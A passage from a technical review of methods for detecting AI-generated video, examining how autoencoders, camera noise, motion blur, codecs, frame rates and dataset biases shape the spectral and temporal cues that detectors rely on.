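| What happens to the wave in the reconstruction | Distance d | Change in power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its amplitude halves | 0.25 | −75% |
| It disappears | 1 | −100% |
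| Its amplitude doubles | 1 | +300% |
| It keeps its amplitude but gets a random phase | 2 on average | none |

The division by Σ|X|² also affects the pattern. Under the 1/f² law, a wave at 0.4 cycles per pixel has one sixty-fourth the power of a wave at 0.05, so an error of the same absolute size counts 64 times as much at the higher frequency. Horizons, walls and door frames give many pictures extra power along the horizontal and vertical axes, so errors there count for less. An autoencoder that added the same error at every frequency would therefore still produce a map somewhat like the one Corvi and colleagues found.

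They chose this normalization because a small error stands out more where the real signal is weak. Their map is a good guide to where a reconstruction differs most from the original in relative terms, but not to where the autoencoder makes its largest absolute errors.

Sun and colleagues made similar pairs using four autoencoders, from Wan2.1, HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, then resized and compressed each original and its reconstruction in the same way. In 1,500 pairs, the reconstruction had less detail than the original 98% of the time and less noise 95% of the time. Six other simple statistics barely changed.

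They measure detail by the variance of the frame after a Laplacian filter, on a logarithmic scale. This filter multiplies the power of the finest vertical stripes, at 0.5 cycles per pixel, by 16, but multiplies the power of stripes at 0.1 cycles per pixel by only about 0.15. The variance therefore mostly measures high-frequency energy, with a gradual cutoff. The direction of the change is very consistent across the pairs, but a count of pairs doesn't show how large the change is.

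Both paired tests start from real footage. When generating a new video, the decoder works from a generator's latent, which may encode more or less fine detail than a real scene's would. The tests are therefore strong evidence that these autoencoders smooth the video they reconstruct, but only indirect evidence of how sharp a generated video is.

### Too little detail or too much

Many papers nonetheless treat smoothness as a general property of generated video. Hong and colleagues list blurred edges, weak texture and an unnaturally smooth look among its common flaws, and designed part of their detector to find missing high frequencies. They give no spectrum or energy ratio comparing real and generated video. Adding frequency features to their basic detector helped it catch more generated videos but lowered its precision from 91.3% to 90.1%. They suggest that some real videos have similar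 frequency characteristics to generated ones.

Work on still images gives the idea some support. *CSFlow* (2026) links the "cartoonish" look of some generated images to weak power at middle and high frequencies. It measures the error of a generator's spectrum in each frequency band f as

E(f) = | log P_generated(f) − log P_real(f) |

where P is the power averaged over all directions and over many images. The method that the paper proposes lowers this error at every frequency, and most of all between 1/32 and 1/8 cycles per pixel. Those waves are 8 to 32 pixels long, much coarser than strands of hair or the weave of a shirt. The absolute value in the formula also hides the direction of the error, since half the correct power and twice the correct power give the same E.

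A realism score in *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) also doesn't distinguish too little fine detail from too much. It compares the finest wavelet energy of a generated image with that of typical real images, and is near 1 when the amount is normal and near 0 when it is far too low or far too high. The paper introduces the score to measure a shortage, but an image full of spurious grain could also score low.

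By contrast, in Li and colleagues' direct comparison of real and generated video, power fell more steeply at high spatial frequencies in the real video than in any of the generated video. Relative to its coarse detail, the generated video in their sample therefore had more fine detail than the real video.

That result depends on the real footage, which they took from existing collections such as Kinetics, a set of clips of people performing actions. They attribute the steep fall in its spectrum to motion blur, resizing and compression. Sharp footage from a good camera on a tripod might have had more high-frequency energy than the generated clips.

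The two results don't contradict each other, because the comparisons differ. An autoencoded clip usually has less fine detail than the original, but a generated clip can still have more than an unrelated clip recorded on a phone and compressed by a website. When Sun and colleagues trained their own detector, they were concerned that part of it would learn to treat smoothness as a sign of generation and miss sharp videos from commercial generators, so they labelled the reconstructions as real for that part.

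Energy can be misplaced whether or not the total is right, and a single frame can have all three faults. Suppose a real frame has equal power at all of the roughly 400 entries in the ring at 0.25 cycles per pixel. A generator produces 30% too little power at 398 of them and 50 times the real power at the other two, a peak and its mirror image. The average over the ring is then about 95% of the real value. A radial curve would look almost normal, a map like that of Corvi and colleagues would show the bright peak, and a viewer might notice only that the cloth looked soft.

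### Dots and patches

Energy can also be in the wrong parts of the picture, which Fourier spectra cannot show, though the evidence for this is thinner. In the supplement to *SVD-Det*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues compress a frame and subtract the compressed copy from the original, leaving the detail that compression removed. This detail appears as randomly scattered dots in videos from ordinary users, but as block-like patches in generated frames. They interpret the patches as a distortion at lower frequencies.

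Yang and colleagues base this observation on example frames from one real source and seven generated ones, with no spectrum, count or statistical test. They don't say how they chose the frames or how often the pattern fails. Sensor noise could explain the dots, because it is fine, random and among the first things a codec discards. If so, the dots indicate a noisy sensor more than a real scene. Real video from a phone that removes noise before saving might then show patches, and a generated clip with added film grain might show dots.

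A proper test could use the spectrum of the difference image. A single bright pixel has equal power at all spatial frequencies, while a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels has about four fifths of its energy below 0.125 cycles per pixel in both directions. Hoyer sparsity would not work, because it depends only on the size of the changes and would stay the same if the pixels of a patch were scattered across the frame. Averaging the spectra over many matched pairs would show whether the contrast is real, and comparing noisy cameras with clean ones would show whether it has anything to do with generation.

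Real scenes contain strong fine detail in some places, such as hair and foliage, and almost none in others. Zhang and Wan (2026), in *SpecSem-Net*, found that this variation makes generated video harder to detect. They filtered out everything below about 0.14 cycles per pixel and trained a network on what was left. It averaged 70% accuracy on real clips and videos from five recent commercial generators, where guessing would give 50%. A network that used only the content of the unfiltered frames reached 56%. A system that used the content features to set how strongly it weighted the fine detail reached 87%.

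Zhang and Wan infer that a detector can judge fine detail more easily when it has information about what the detail belongs to. For example, an amount of high-frequency energy that is normal in a hedge would be suspicious in a clear sky. They did not report separate results for clips with a lot of hair or leaves, so the improvement is consistent with their explanation but does not directly establish it.

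## What cameras and compression do to the same frequencies

Real clips are an imperfect reference in these comparisons because cameras and software alter the high frequencies in which researchers look for signs of generation. The camera adds noise and motion blur, and software usually resizes and compresses the recording before anyone computes a spectrum.

### Noise, blur and resizing

A camera sensor counts photons, which arrive at random, so two successive frames of the same grey wall differ slightly at every pixel. If this noise is independent in every pixel and every frame, its average power is the same at all spatial and temporal frequencies. The power of a typical scene falls as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, so the noise matters most at high spatial frequencies. Suppose the scene and the noise have equal power at 0.25 cycles per pixel. The scene then has 25 times the noise's power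 at 0.05 cycles per pixel, but only a quarter of it at 0.5. A dim, grainy clip can therefore have a lot of high-frequency energy without much real detail.

The noise also changes from frame to frame. In 16 frames of a motionless scene, all of the scene's energy is at w = 0, while fifteen sixteenths of the noise energy is at other temporal frequencies. Neither motion nor lighting explains this change, so it counts as flicker even though the footage is real. Cameras also leave a faint fixed signature, as Corvi and colleagues note, and it stays on the same pixels while the scene moves.

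Motion blur removes fine detail. While the shutter is open, a moving edge smears across L = s · v pixels, where v is its speed in pixels per frame and s is the share of the frame interval for which the shutter stays open. Averaging a wave over that distance multiplies its amplitude by

B(u) = sin(πuL) / (πuL)

where u is the spatial frequency along the direction of motion. The next table gives the power that remains, B², if the shutter is open half the time, a common choice in film.

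| Speed (pixels per frame) | Smear (pixels) | Power left in stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel | Power left in a fold at 0.05 cycles per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 81% | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | 41% | 97% |
| 8 | 4 | 0% | 88% |

When a man moves eight pixels per frame, motion blur removes the stripes on his shirt but hardly changes its folds. If he walks sideways, it removes only vertical stripes, because horizontal stripes don't vary along the direction of motion. The blur doesn't reduce sensor noise, so a blurred sleeve can still be covered in sharp grain.

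Shrinking a frame removes its finest detail and shifts the rest to higher frequencies. With an ideal filter, a 1/f² spectrum would keep its slope, but practical filters often weaken the finest remaining detail. Enlarging a frame from 1,280 to 1,920 pixels wide leaves almost nothing above 0.33 cycles per pixel, so the spectrum drops sharply there. Cropping causes none of these changes. *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023) compared faces cropped to 156 pixels with larger crops shrunk to the same size, and found that their high-frequency content differed.

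### How a codec changes the spectrum

H.264, the most common codec in this research, starts by predicting parts of frames from other frames. An I-frame uses no other frame, a P-frame uses an earlier frame, and a B-frame uses an earlier and a later one. The encoder splits P- and B-frames into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, finds a good match for each block in another frame, and stores the offset between the two as a *motion vector*. Besides that vector, it needs to store only the difference between the block and its match.

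The *discrete cosine transform* (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform, turns that difference into frequency coefficients, in blocks 4 or 8 pixels wide. The encoder rounds each coefficient c to a multiple of a step q:

c′ = q · round(c / q)

With a quantization step of 32, a coarse coefficient of 100 rounds to 96, while a fine one of 12 rounds to 0. Rounding erases weak coefficients at any frequency, though *Anti-Compression Contrastive Facial Forgery Detection* (2023) describes it as erasing high frequencies and keeping low ones. A high-contrast edge can survive because its coefficients are large even at high frequencies, but faint cloth texture often disappears.

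Rounding also affects how grain changes from frame to frame. If the whole difference for a block rounds to zero, the decoder copies the matching block, including its grain. Noise that was independent in each frame then stays still or moves with the surface, so compression can make real footage steadier than the camera recorded it. The grain changes abruptly at the next I-frame. If I-frames come every 12 frames, this change repeats at 0.083 cycles per frame, so a regular rhythm in a clip may come from compression rather than a generator.

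*SynthForensics* (2026), a benchmark of generated videos of people, separates the effect of the file format from the effect of rounding. It uses H.264 compression, whose quality setting is called the *constant rate factor* (CRF). A CRF of 0 is lossless, and the rounding step doubles about every six points. Re-encoding at CRF 0 changed average detector scores by at most one percentage point. At CRF 40, the best face-forgery detectors lost 25 to 40 points on one test set. Milder compression can also reduce accuracy. In *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?*, an H.264 setting of 23 cut one detector's accuracy from 98% to 61.2%.

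### The steep spectrum of real video

Li and colleagues describe a video frame v as a pristine picture x that has gone through most of this chain:

v = Codec(Resize(MotionBlur(x)))

The formula leaves out sensor noise, which adds high-frequency energy. The losses in the chain would explain why, in the radial spectra, high-frequency energy fell off more steeply in real video than in either still images or generated video. A detector that treats missing fine detail as a sign of generation could therefore flag an ordinary phone clip from a website.

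Li and colleagues also compared DCT coefficients from video frames and JPEG photographs, leaving out each block's average brightness. The video frames had many more zeros and a sharper peak of values near zero, and saving the frames again as JPEGs sharpened the peak further. Coarse rounding produces this pattern, which they attribute to prediction between frames, variable block sizes and a rounding step that adapts to the content. However, a blurred frame has small coefficients for fine detail even before compression, and the photographs and videos came from different collections, so it is hard to tell how much of the peak is due to compression alone.

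The noise spectra of the real videos had a bright cross along the horizontal and vertical axes, while those of images were more spread out. The edges of codec blocks probably contribute to the cross. The vertical edges don't vary from top to bottom, so all their energy is on the horizontal frequency axis. Horizontal edges put energy on the vertical axis in the same way.

### Generated video before and after compression

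Corvi and colleagues also compressed their generated videos and computed the spectra again. For OpenSora-Plan, compression removed most peaks from the spatial spectrum and all peaks from the space-time spectra. A peak on the diagonal remained, and new peaks appeared along the horizontal and vertical axes, much like those in compressed real video. Compressed videos from Allegro, CogVideoX 1.5 and NOVA also kept some of their traces, mainly along the diagonals.

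Corvi and colleagues conclude that compression affects the diagonals less. This is probably mainly because the codec adds few peaks of its own there. H.264 probably doesn't preserve diagonal waves especially well, since its Main profile, which they used for their datasets, applies the same quantization step to every frequency in a block, and diagonal waves are often weak to begin with.

The CRF values in the datasets ranged from 16 to 30. A clip that several messaging apps have re-encoded may be much more degraded and may lose the diagonal peaks.

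### When the codec gives the answer away

Codec traces can mislead detectors if the real and generated videos in a dataset use different codecs. Diffusion Video Forensics (DVF) is a public dataset for training and testing detectors. Its real videos use MPEG-4 Part 2, an older codec, while most of its generated videos use H.264. Corvi and colleagues excluded DVF from their tests for this reason.

Real and generated clips can differ in length and frame rate as well as codec. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, sampled DVF and found that a typical real clip had 484 frames at 30 frames per second, while a typical generated one had 36 frames at 8 frames per second. They trained a simple classifier using only the number of I-, P- and B-frames in each file, with no pixel data. It reached an AUC of 0.893, where AUC is the chance of ranking a random generated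 video above a random real one, and 0.5 is guessing.

MM-Det, a detector trained on DVF, did badly on other data. In Corvi and colleagues' tests on 15 generators, its *balanced accuracy* (the mean of its accuracy on real videos and on generated ones) averaged 42.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 1.3% on CogVideoX 1.5 and 0.1% on HotShot, and averaged about 49% on the other 13.

The 1.3% balanced accuracy helps to explain the scores near 50%. To score that low, MM-Det must have mislabelled at least 97% of the real clips. Corvi and colleagues paired the same 300 real clips with several other generators, so MM-Det must have called nearly everything in those tests generated too. A detector that had learned to treat H.264 as a sign of generation would do this, since the real clips were in H.264.

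Corvi and colleagues blame the bias in DVF. When they retrained MM-Det on Pyramid Flow videos and real videos encoded with the same codec, its average rose to 71.6%. The retraining also changed the generator and the subject matter, so matching the codecs may not explain the whole increase. After retraining, its AUC for CogVideoX 1.5 and HotShot was still zero, which suggests a separate problem with those two.

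Detectors can learn a codec mismatch as a shortcut, but not all of them do, which counts against a simple codec explanation. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) recreated DVF's codec mismatch and found that it barely changed detectors' accuracy, except for X3D, a small video classifier.

The most direct test is to change only a clip's codec. Cakiroglu and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the scores of Corvi and colleagues' detector and set it to flag 5% of the real clips in its training benchmark. It flagged 24–27% of DVF's real clips in their original MPEG-4 form but at most 6% of the same clips after conversion to H.264, so most of the false alarms came from the codec.

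Similar mismatches can distort robustness tests. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one image detector seemed to improve under heavy JPEG compression. The real images were already JPEGs and the generated ones were lossless PNGs, so the extra compression initially did less harm to the real images. Applying the same light compression to all the images beforehand shifted the overall scores by only about 0.01, but it changed the trend under heavier compression. A robustness test can therefore be unsound even when such a correction barely changes the overall scores.

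### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs real and generated videos with the same codec, quality settings, resolution and frame rate, and with similar subject matter. Clip length should also match, since length alone can separate DVF's real and generated clips fairly well.

Re-encoding videos with the same codec doesn't erase their earlier history. Ma and colleagues converted every video in their benchmark, AIGVDBench, to H.264, but its real clips had already been compressed with MPEG-4 Part 2. Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded those real clips and five other collections of real video with identical settings. Statistics of the motion vectors still separated AIGVDBench's real clips from each of the other collections, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.97. Since all of these videos were real, generation can't explain the differences. The earlier compression might, as might differences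 in how people filmed and edited the clips.

Frame rate can also mislead a detector. In the GenVidBench benchmark, the real clips run at 30 frames per second, and most of the generated ones that Cakiroglu and colleagues compared run at 8 to 10. The detector ReStraV takes more frames from a two-second window than these slower clips contain, so it repeats some of them. In this benchmark, it did so only for generated clips. When Cakiroglu and colleagues converted all the clips to 8 frames per second, ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60.

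The same procedure resized every frame to 512 by 512 pixels, which removes the finest detail from larger frames. Cakiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that a score may drop after such conversions partly because they removed real signs of generation along with the bias. Choosing clips that already match, or cropping them to the same size, preserves more of the evidence.

Corvi and colleagues matched both the captions and the codec in their test set. Their generated test videos still ranged from 12 to 30 frames per second and from 640 by 352 to 1,360 by 768 pixels, so some differences in the spectra could reflect format. A difference found at one codec setting may also be absent at another. According to *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), some existing benchmarks convert every video to a single codec setting, but none varies re-encoding as a controlled factor.

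## Flickering detail or unnatural steadiness

Studies of how generated video changes over time have reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Some find that neighbouring frames resemble each other more than they do in real footage, which researchers call *over-coherence*. Others find that generated frames keep changing in ways that the motion in the scene can't explain. Researchers have built detectors based on each finding and report that both kinds work.

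Most of these detectors compare *features* rather than pixels. A frame's features are a list of several hundred numbers, produced by a network already trained for another purpose. The list can serve as the coordinates of a point, so a video becomes a path through *feature space*, with one step between each pair of neighbouring frames. Much of the conflict is about the shape of this path.

### Neighbouring frames that are too alike

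The main evidence for over-coherence comes from Brokman, Rachmil and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Detection of Text-to-video Generations via Over-coherence*. They take features e from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, and compare neighbouring frames by the cosine of the angle between their features:

s(t) = (eₜ · eₜ₊₁) / (|eₜ| |eₜ₊₁|)

For each clip, the method finds the highest and lowest of these similarities. If the highest is over a set threshold, itself above 0.99, the video has almost frozen for a moment, and the highest similarity becomes the clip's score. Otherwise the score is the lowest similarity, which is high only if no two neighbouring frames differ much. A high score counts as a sign of generation.

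The test used 54,400 videos, including the output of 22 generators, and took 16 frames from nearly every video. It compared each set of generated clips with two sets of real ones.

| Generated clips | AUC against GenVideo's real clips | AUC against VideoFeedback's real clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenVideo | 0.851 | 0.796 |
| HunyuanVideo, Wan2.1 and LTX-Video | 0.863 | 0.826 |
| VideoFeedback | 0.801 | 0.727 |
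| Average | 0.838 | 0.783 |

Changing only the real clips moves the AUC by 0.04 to 0.07, and frame rate may be one reason. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that GenVideo distributes its real test clips at 3 frames per second, although the originals run at 25 to 30. Its generated clips typically run at 8, so an object moving at the same speed travels 2.7 times as far between neighbouring real frames as between generated ones, which makes the real frames less alike. Frame rate is probably not the whole explanation, because Brokman and colleagues also grouped clips by frame rate, using VideoFeedback's real clips, and the AUC stayed fairly stable.

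Two of their other tests suggest that the score has little to do with brief freezes. Using only the lowest similarity reduced the AUC by 0.01, while using only the highest reduced it by 0.06. The result therefore depends mostly on the largest change between neighbouring frames anywhere in the clip. Shuffling the frames within windows of about a second also had little effect on performance. Shuffling destroys the smooth progress of any movement, so the score seems to reflect how similar a clip's frames are overall, though they present this result as robustness. A slow clip would therefore score high, and a single cut would give a real clip a low score. Brokman and colleagues acknowledge that still scenes, slide shows and footage with a very high frame rate can cause false alarms.

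### Uneven steps and crooked paths

D3, the detector that Zheng and colleagues built, measures how much the step length varies. It samples up to two seconds of video at 8 frames per second and takes features from XCLIP, a relative of CLIP for video. If d(t) is the distance between the features of frames t and t + 1, the score is

σ = standard deviation of [d(t) − d(t − 1)]

Like acceleration in mechanics, the difference in brackets is large when the video speeds up or slows down. Zheng and colleagues found that real videos fluctuate more, so a low σ suggests that a video was generated.

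Zheng and colleagues report D3's *average precision*, which is near 100% if almost all the clips that a detector ranks as most suspicious are generated. It averaged 98.46% over the ten sources in GenVideo, and about 99% on two other datasets, EvalCrafter and VideoPhy. On VidProM it averaged 88.46%, largely because it was 45.11% on one generator, Text2Video-Zero. They explain that D3 struggles with completely static clips and with chaotic ones, and that Text2Video-Zero relies on an image generator. Unusual steadiness is therefore not common to all generated video.

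The GenVideo result may also be partly due to the real clips' frame rate of 3 frames per second. To get 8 frames per second from such a clip, a sampler has to repeat frames. A man walking at a constant pace would then produce steps of 0, 0, d, 0, 0, d, 0, d and so on, and σ would be about 0.85d. The same walk filmed at 8 frames per second would have a σ of zero. If D3 sampled the clips this way, part of the "volatility" of real video came from the files' low frame rate.

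The evidence for abnormal change includes ReStraV, the detector in Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025), *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*. It measures the angle θ by which the path turns at each frame. If Δ(t) is the step from frame t to frame t + 1, then

cos θ = (Δ(t) · Δ(t − 1)) / (|Δ(t)| |Δ(t − 1)|)

Real videos followed straighter paths than generated ones. On VidProM, ReStraV reached an accuracy of 97.17% and an AUC of 0.986.

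A path can be both crooked and over-coherent because the measurements capture different properties of its steps. Cosine similarity depends mainly on how long the steps are, D3 on how unevenly their length changes, and ReStraV on their direction. The next table compares two invented paths of seven steps each.

| | Zigzag: every step has length 1, with right-angle turns left and right | Straight line: step lengths 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 |
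| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest step | 1 | 3 |
| D3's σ | 0 | 2 |
| Average turn | 90° | 0° |

The zigzag would count as the generated video on all three measures because it has smaller steps, a steadier pace and sharper turns. A generated clip can therefore have neighbouring frames that are too alike, while the small changes between them follow no consistent direction.

### Change that motion does not explain

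Umar and colleagues found something closer to flicker when they measured how much of the change between frames remains after motion compensation. They compared 519 real clips with 448 clips from seven generators. More of the change remained in a generated clip than in a real one 79% of the time (AUC 0.792).

The separation depended strongly on the generator, from 0.942 for Open-Sora Plan to 0.764 for Cosmos-3 Nano. The Cosmos figure may be more informative because it comes from 166 pairs in which a real and a generated clip share scene content. In the other comparisons, the subjects and the filming also differ.

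The average deficit in 50 real clips was 0.43, meaning that motion compensation left 43% of the change unexplained. Swapping two neighbouring frames among the 16 raised the average to 0.71, which shows that the measure responds to a short disturbance. Skipping every other frame in the original clips raised it from 0.43 to 0.62 without adding any flicker, probably because motion is harder to estimate across larger gaps. A generated clip with a low frame rate could have a high deficit for the same reason.

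Using the deficit to detect generated video also produces many false alarms. In a smaller comparison of real clips with clips from Stable Video Diffusion, a threshold that caught 91% of the generated clips also flagged 37% of the real ones. With 32 matched pairs, the AUC fell from 0.84 at 30 frames per second to 0.58 at 15 and 0.50 at 10, which is no better than guessing.

In the most revealing test, Umar and colleagues used the same formula to compute the deficit from shrunken frames, image classifier features, and the latents of two autoencoders.

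| What the deficit compares | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Frames shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.384 |
| Features from ResNet-50, an image classifier | 0.541 |
| Latents from Stable Video Diffusion's autoencoder | 0.796 |
| Latents from Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder | 0.828 |

An AUC of 0.384 means that the real clip had the higher deficit in about 62% of comparisons. Generated video therefore looked steadier than real video when measured in the pixels of downscaled frames, but less steady when measured in latents. Changing the representation can thus produce the apparent conflict between flicker and over-coherence, even within one study that uses a single formula.

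### What the features leave out

Resolution is part of the explanation. D3 crops a tenth off the longer side of each frame and shrinks the rest to 224 by 224 pixels. For a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, this removes everything above about 0.10 cycles per pixel across the frame and 0.16 down it. Shirt stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel vanish before the frame reaches the network. CLIP usually takes pictures of the same size. Lower-resolution videos lose less, so the same detector receives finer detail from them than from high-resolution ones.

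CLIP is trained to match images with captions. A caption might mention a woman with long hair by a hedge, but not the position of each strand or leaf, so training does little to make CLIP preserve that detail. CLIP also reduces the whole frame to one list of numbers. If the woman stays in place while a generator redraws her hair in every frame, those numbers may hardly change, and the video would count as over-coherent even though her hair visibly flickers.

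Unlike the classifier, an autoencoder has to rebuild the picture from its latent, so the latent must record at least some of the texture. It also keeps separate values for each small block of the frame. This could explain why the deficit works better on latents than on the classifier's features, although Umar and colleagues did not establish which property of the latents is responsible. However, their method first resizes every frame to 512 by 512 pixels. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide, this removes horizontal detail above 0.2 cycles per pixel, including the shirt's stripes.

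A third description of generated video concerns the form of the changes between frames more than their amount. MPF-Net, a detector from January 2026, is based on the premise that these changes are structured in generated video, while camera noise makes them random in real footage. Suppose that in one shot of a plain wall, sensor noise changes every pixel independently, and in another, broad patches of the wall slowly brighten and darken. The two shots could have the same average difference between frames and the same flicker score, but their difference images would have very different spatial spectra. This description is compatible with both over-coherence and flicker, because a generated clip could change less than a real one overall and still change in patches where a camera would produce grain.

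Compression makes the contrast harder to use, because copied grain leaves real video with fewer random differences and block edges add structured ones.

### Less movement as a common cause

All these findings could also have a simpler cause, which is that the generated videos move less. *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection* (Michels, Jorissen and Michiels, 2026) reports that this is generally true in the datasets researchers use. Less movement makes neighbouring frames more alike, and it reduces D3's σ, because halving every step also halves the variation between steps. It can also make a path more crooked and increase the deficit.

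To see why, suppose that steady movement shifts a frame's features by a distance m in a fixed direction. Noise also displaces every frame's features by an independent random amount with mean square s. A step then has a mean squared length of m² + 2s, because it includes the noise of two frames. Successive steps share the noise of the frame between them, but with opposite signs, so

cos θ ≈ (m² − s) / (m² + 2s)

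If motion compensation removes all the movement and leaves the noise, the deficit is 2s / (m² + 2s). Halving the movement divides m² by four, which gives the following results.

| | m² = 10s | Half the movement, m² = 2.5s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared distance between neighbouring frames | 12s | 4.5s |
| Typical turn of the path | 41° | 71° |
| Deficit after motion compensation | 0.17 | 0.44 |

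The differences in this example don't depend on whether a video is generated. A real clip of someone sitting still would have more similar frames, a more crooked path and more unexplained change than a real clip of someone walking. The model is a simplification, since noise may not affect features and latents equally and large movements introduce other errors, but it shows that findings that sound opposite can share one cause.

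Michels and colleagues evaluated four motion-based detectors and found that all performed close to chance on a dataset in which generated clips did not move less than real ones. Rebalancing the existing data and applying simple spatial changes to the frames also severely reduced the detectors' performance. An existing frequency-based detector performed well on all the datasets.

Michels and colleagues don't name the four detectors in their abstract, so we can't assume the result applies to every study above. Cakiroglu and colleagues, who summarize the work, identify ReStraV as one of the detectors examined, but they count three that fell to chance, whereas in the abstract all four did. D3 and the CLIP-based score both measure quantities that depend on the amount of movement, but it would be premature to treat the criticism as a direct refutation of either.

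ReStraV's clearest problem is again repeated frames, which affect any clip below 12 frames per second. Michels and colleagues found that a single feature that detects these repeats is nearly as accurate as ReStraV. Cakiroglu and colleagues confirmed the effect on real footage. A classifier they trained on ReStraV's features flagged 5% of AIGVDBench's real clips as generated at their original frame rate, but 72% of the same clips after conversion to 8 frames per second.

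Repeated frames don't explain everything, however. When every clip in AIGVDBench ran at 8 frames per second, ReStraV's features still reached an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.601 on GenVidBench. The uncertainty range for the AIGVDBench result is wide, from 0.66 to 0.94, but entirely above chance. The path's shape may therefore contain some evidence of generation, though much less than the original AUC of 0.986 suggests.

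Other controls also suggest that movement is not the sole cause. Cakiroglu and colleagues matched real and generated clips by the amount of motion, and no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.016. This doesn't necessarily contradict the collapse that Michels and colleagues found, because matching clips within a benchmark leaves its other biases in place, including frame rate, while a different dataset can remove several at once. The small change shows that the scores in those benchmarks did not depend mainly on the amount of motion, but it doesn't show that they depended on differences caused by generation.

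*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a detector that reads the motion vectors in compressed files. For CogVideo, the AUC was 0.90 before matching the amount of motion, 0.91 afterwards, and 0.81 within groups of clips with similar motion. On the hardest generators, the AUC was between 0.43 and 0.55 even before matching, so there was no signal to test. Four simple statistics of overall motion also worked better on unfamiliar generators than the full set of thirteen, which included the frequencies at which motion varied over time.

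Umar and colleagues also grouped their clips by motion. The deficit's AUC was 0.658 for clips that moved less than 1.6 pixels per frame, 0.824 for those between 1.6 and 4, and 0.852 for those above that. The difference between real and generated clips remained within each group and was larger where there was more motion, which suggests that lower motion isn't the only reason generated clips had a higher deficit. The groups are broad, though, and dividing clips by pixels per frame doesn't equalize their frame rates.

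Describing generated video as having less movement may be too simple. Dalkilic and Kurban (2025), in *Temporal Realism Evaluation of Generated Videos*, compared the motion vectors of real clips with those of eight generators in GenVidBench. All eight differed systematically from real motion, but which generator came closest depended on the statistic. A generator can have a realistic average speed and still distribute movement unrealistically across the frame or over time.

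### Measuring the texture itself

None of these results directly shows whether hair, foliage or fabric is less stable in recent generated video. The CLIP-based study included Wan2.1, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, all from late 2024 or early 2025, but it measured similarity in features. Apart from Cosmos-3 Nano, the generators in the deficit study are mostly from 2023 and 2024. That study's only test on pixels used 64-by-64 frames. Shrinking a frame from 512 to 64 pixels wide removes all detail above 0.0625 cycles per pixel, so the test compared moving shapes and shading and could not measure the stability of individual strands of hair.

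The rhythms that Sun and colleagues found in Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.6 are closer to direct evidence for newer systems, because they show that something in the frames fluctuates regularly. The temporal peaks in Corvi and colleagues' residual spectra support the same idea for several other generators. But both methods measure whole frames at fixed positions. They can't show whether the weave of a sleeve changes as the sleeve moves, or whether the fluctuation is strong enough for a viewer to notice.

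A direct measurement would follow the sleeve, and fine detail makes this difficult. Suppose the estimated motion is wrong by a distance δ. A perfectly coherent wave at spatial frequency u then leaves a residual whose share of the wave's power is

4 sin²(πuδ)

If the motion estimate is off by half a pixel, subtracting one aligned frame from the next leaves 59% of the power of stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel, but only 2.5% of the power of a fold at 0.05. Even a quarter-pixel error leaves 15% of the stripes' power. Without very accurate motion estimates, stable cloth looks like it is flickering, especially in the fine detail that matters here.

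Shots of still subjects avoid most of this error. One could film a motionless person's hair with a fixed camera, generate matching shots, and compare the frame-to-frame changes above a stated spatial frequency, such as 0.125 cycles per pixel. Sensor noise would be the main obstacle, since it also changes in every frame. Filming the same subject at several noise levels would help to separate the noise from changes in the hair itself. This test would not cover moving hair and leaves, where a generator has to move detail across the frame as well as keep it steady.

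## How the autoencoder loses and reinvents fine detail

The decoder builds every pixel from the latent, so the autoencoder limits how much fine detail the video can show, even if every earlier stage works perfectly.

### How much a latent can hold

In many video autoencoders, one position in the latent stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels over 4 frames. With three colour values per pixel, the block contains 8 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 768 values. The encoder replaces them with 16 numbers, a compression of 1 to 48. *LTX-Video* (HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues, 2025) gives this ratio for HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, and 1 to 192 for its own generator. *Delving into Latent Spectral Biasing of Video VAEs for Superior Diffusability* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists settings for Wan 2.2 that give a ratio between these two.

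| Autoencoder | Block (pixels × pixels × frames) | Values in the block | Numbers stored | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX | 8 × 8 × 4 | 768 | 16 | 1 to 48 |
| Wan 2.2 | 16 × 16 × 4 | 3,072 | 48 | 1 to 64 |
| Pyramid Flow, MovieGen | 8 × 8 × 8 | 1,536 | 16 | 1 to 96 |
| LTX-Video | 32 × 32 × 8 | 24,576 | 128 | 1 to 192 |

These ratios count numbers, not bits, so they aren't comparable with a codec's file sizes, but they do give a rough idea of how much detail must be lost. Suppose the 16 numbers recorded only brightness, with no colour and no change over the four frames. They would fill a 4 by 4 grid, with one value for every two pixels in each direction, and the finest stripes this grid could capture would be at 0.25 cycles per pixel. Recording colour or movement as well would leave fewer numbers for the stripes. The same calculation for LTX-Video gives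 about 0.18 cycles per pixel, again assuming no colour and no change, this time over eight frames.

A trained encoder does better than a grid because real pictures are predictable. A few numbers can stand for "striped cloth with this spacing and direction", but they can't also record the position of every loose thread.

An autoencoder usually gives every block the same allotment, whether it shows hair or a blank wall. In *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting*, Dave, Patkuri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the need varies between clips. They dropped every latent position whose values had barely changed since the last one kept at the same place. In clips of people performing actions, this removed 5% of the positions in the busiest clip and 86% in the stillest. A fixed allotment that is generous for a still shot is therefore tight for moving leaves.

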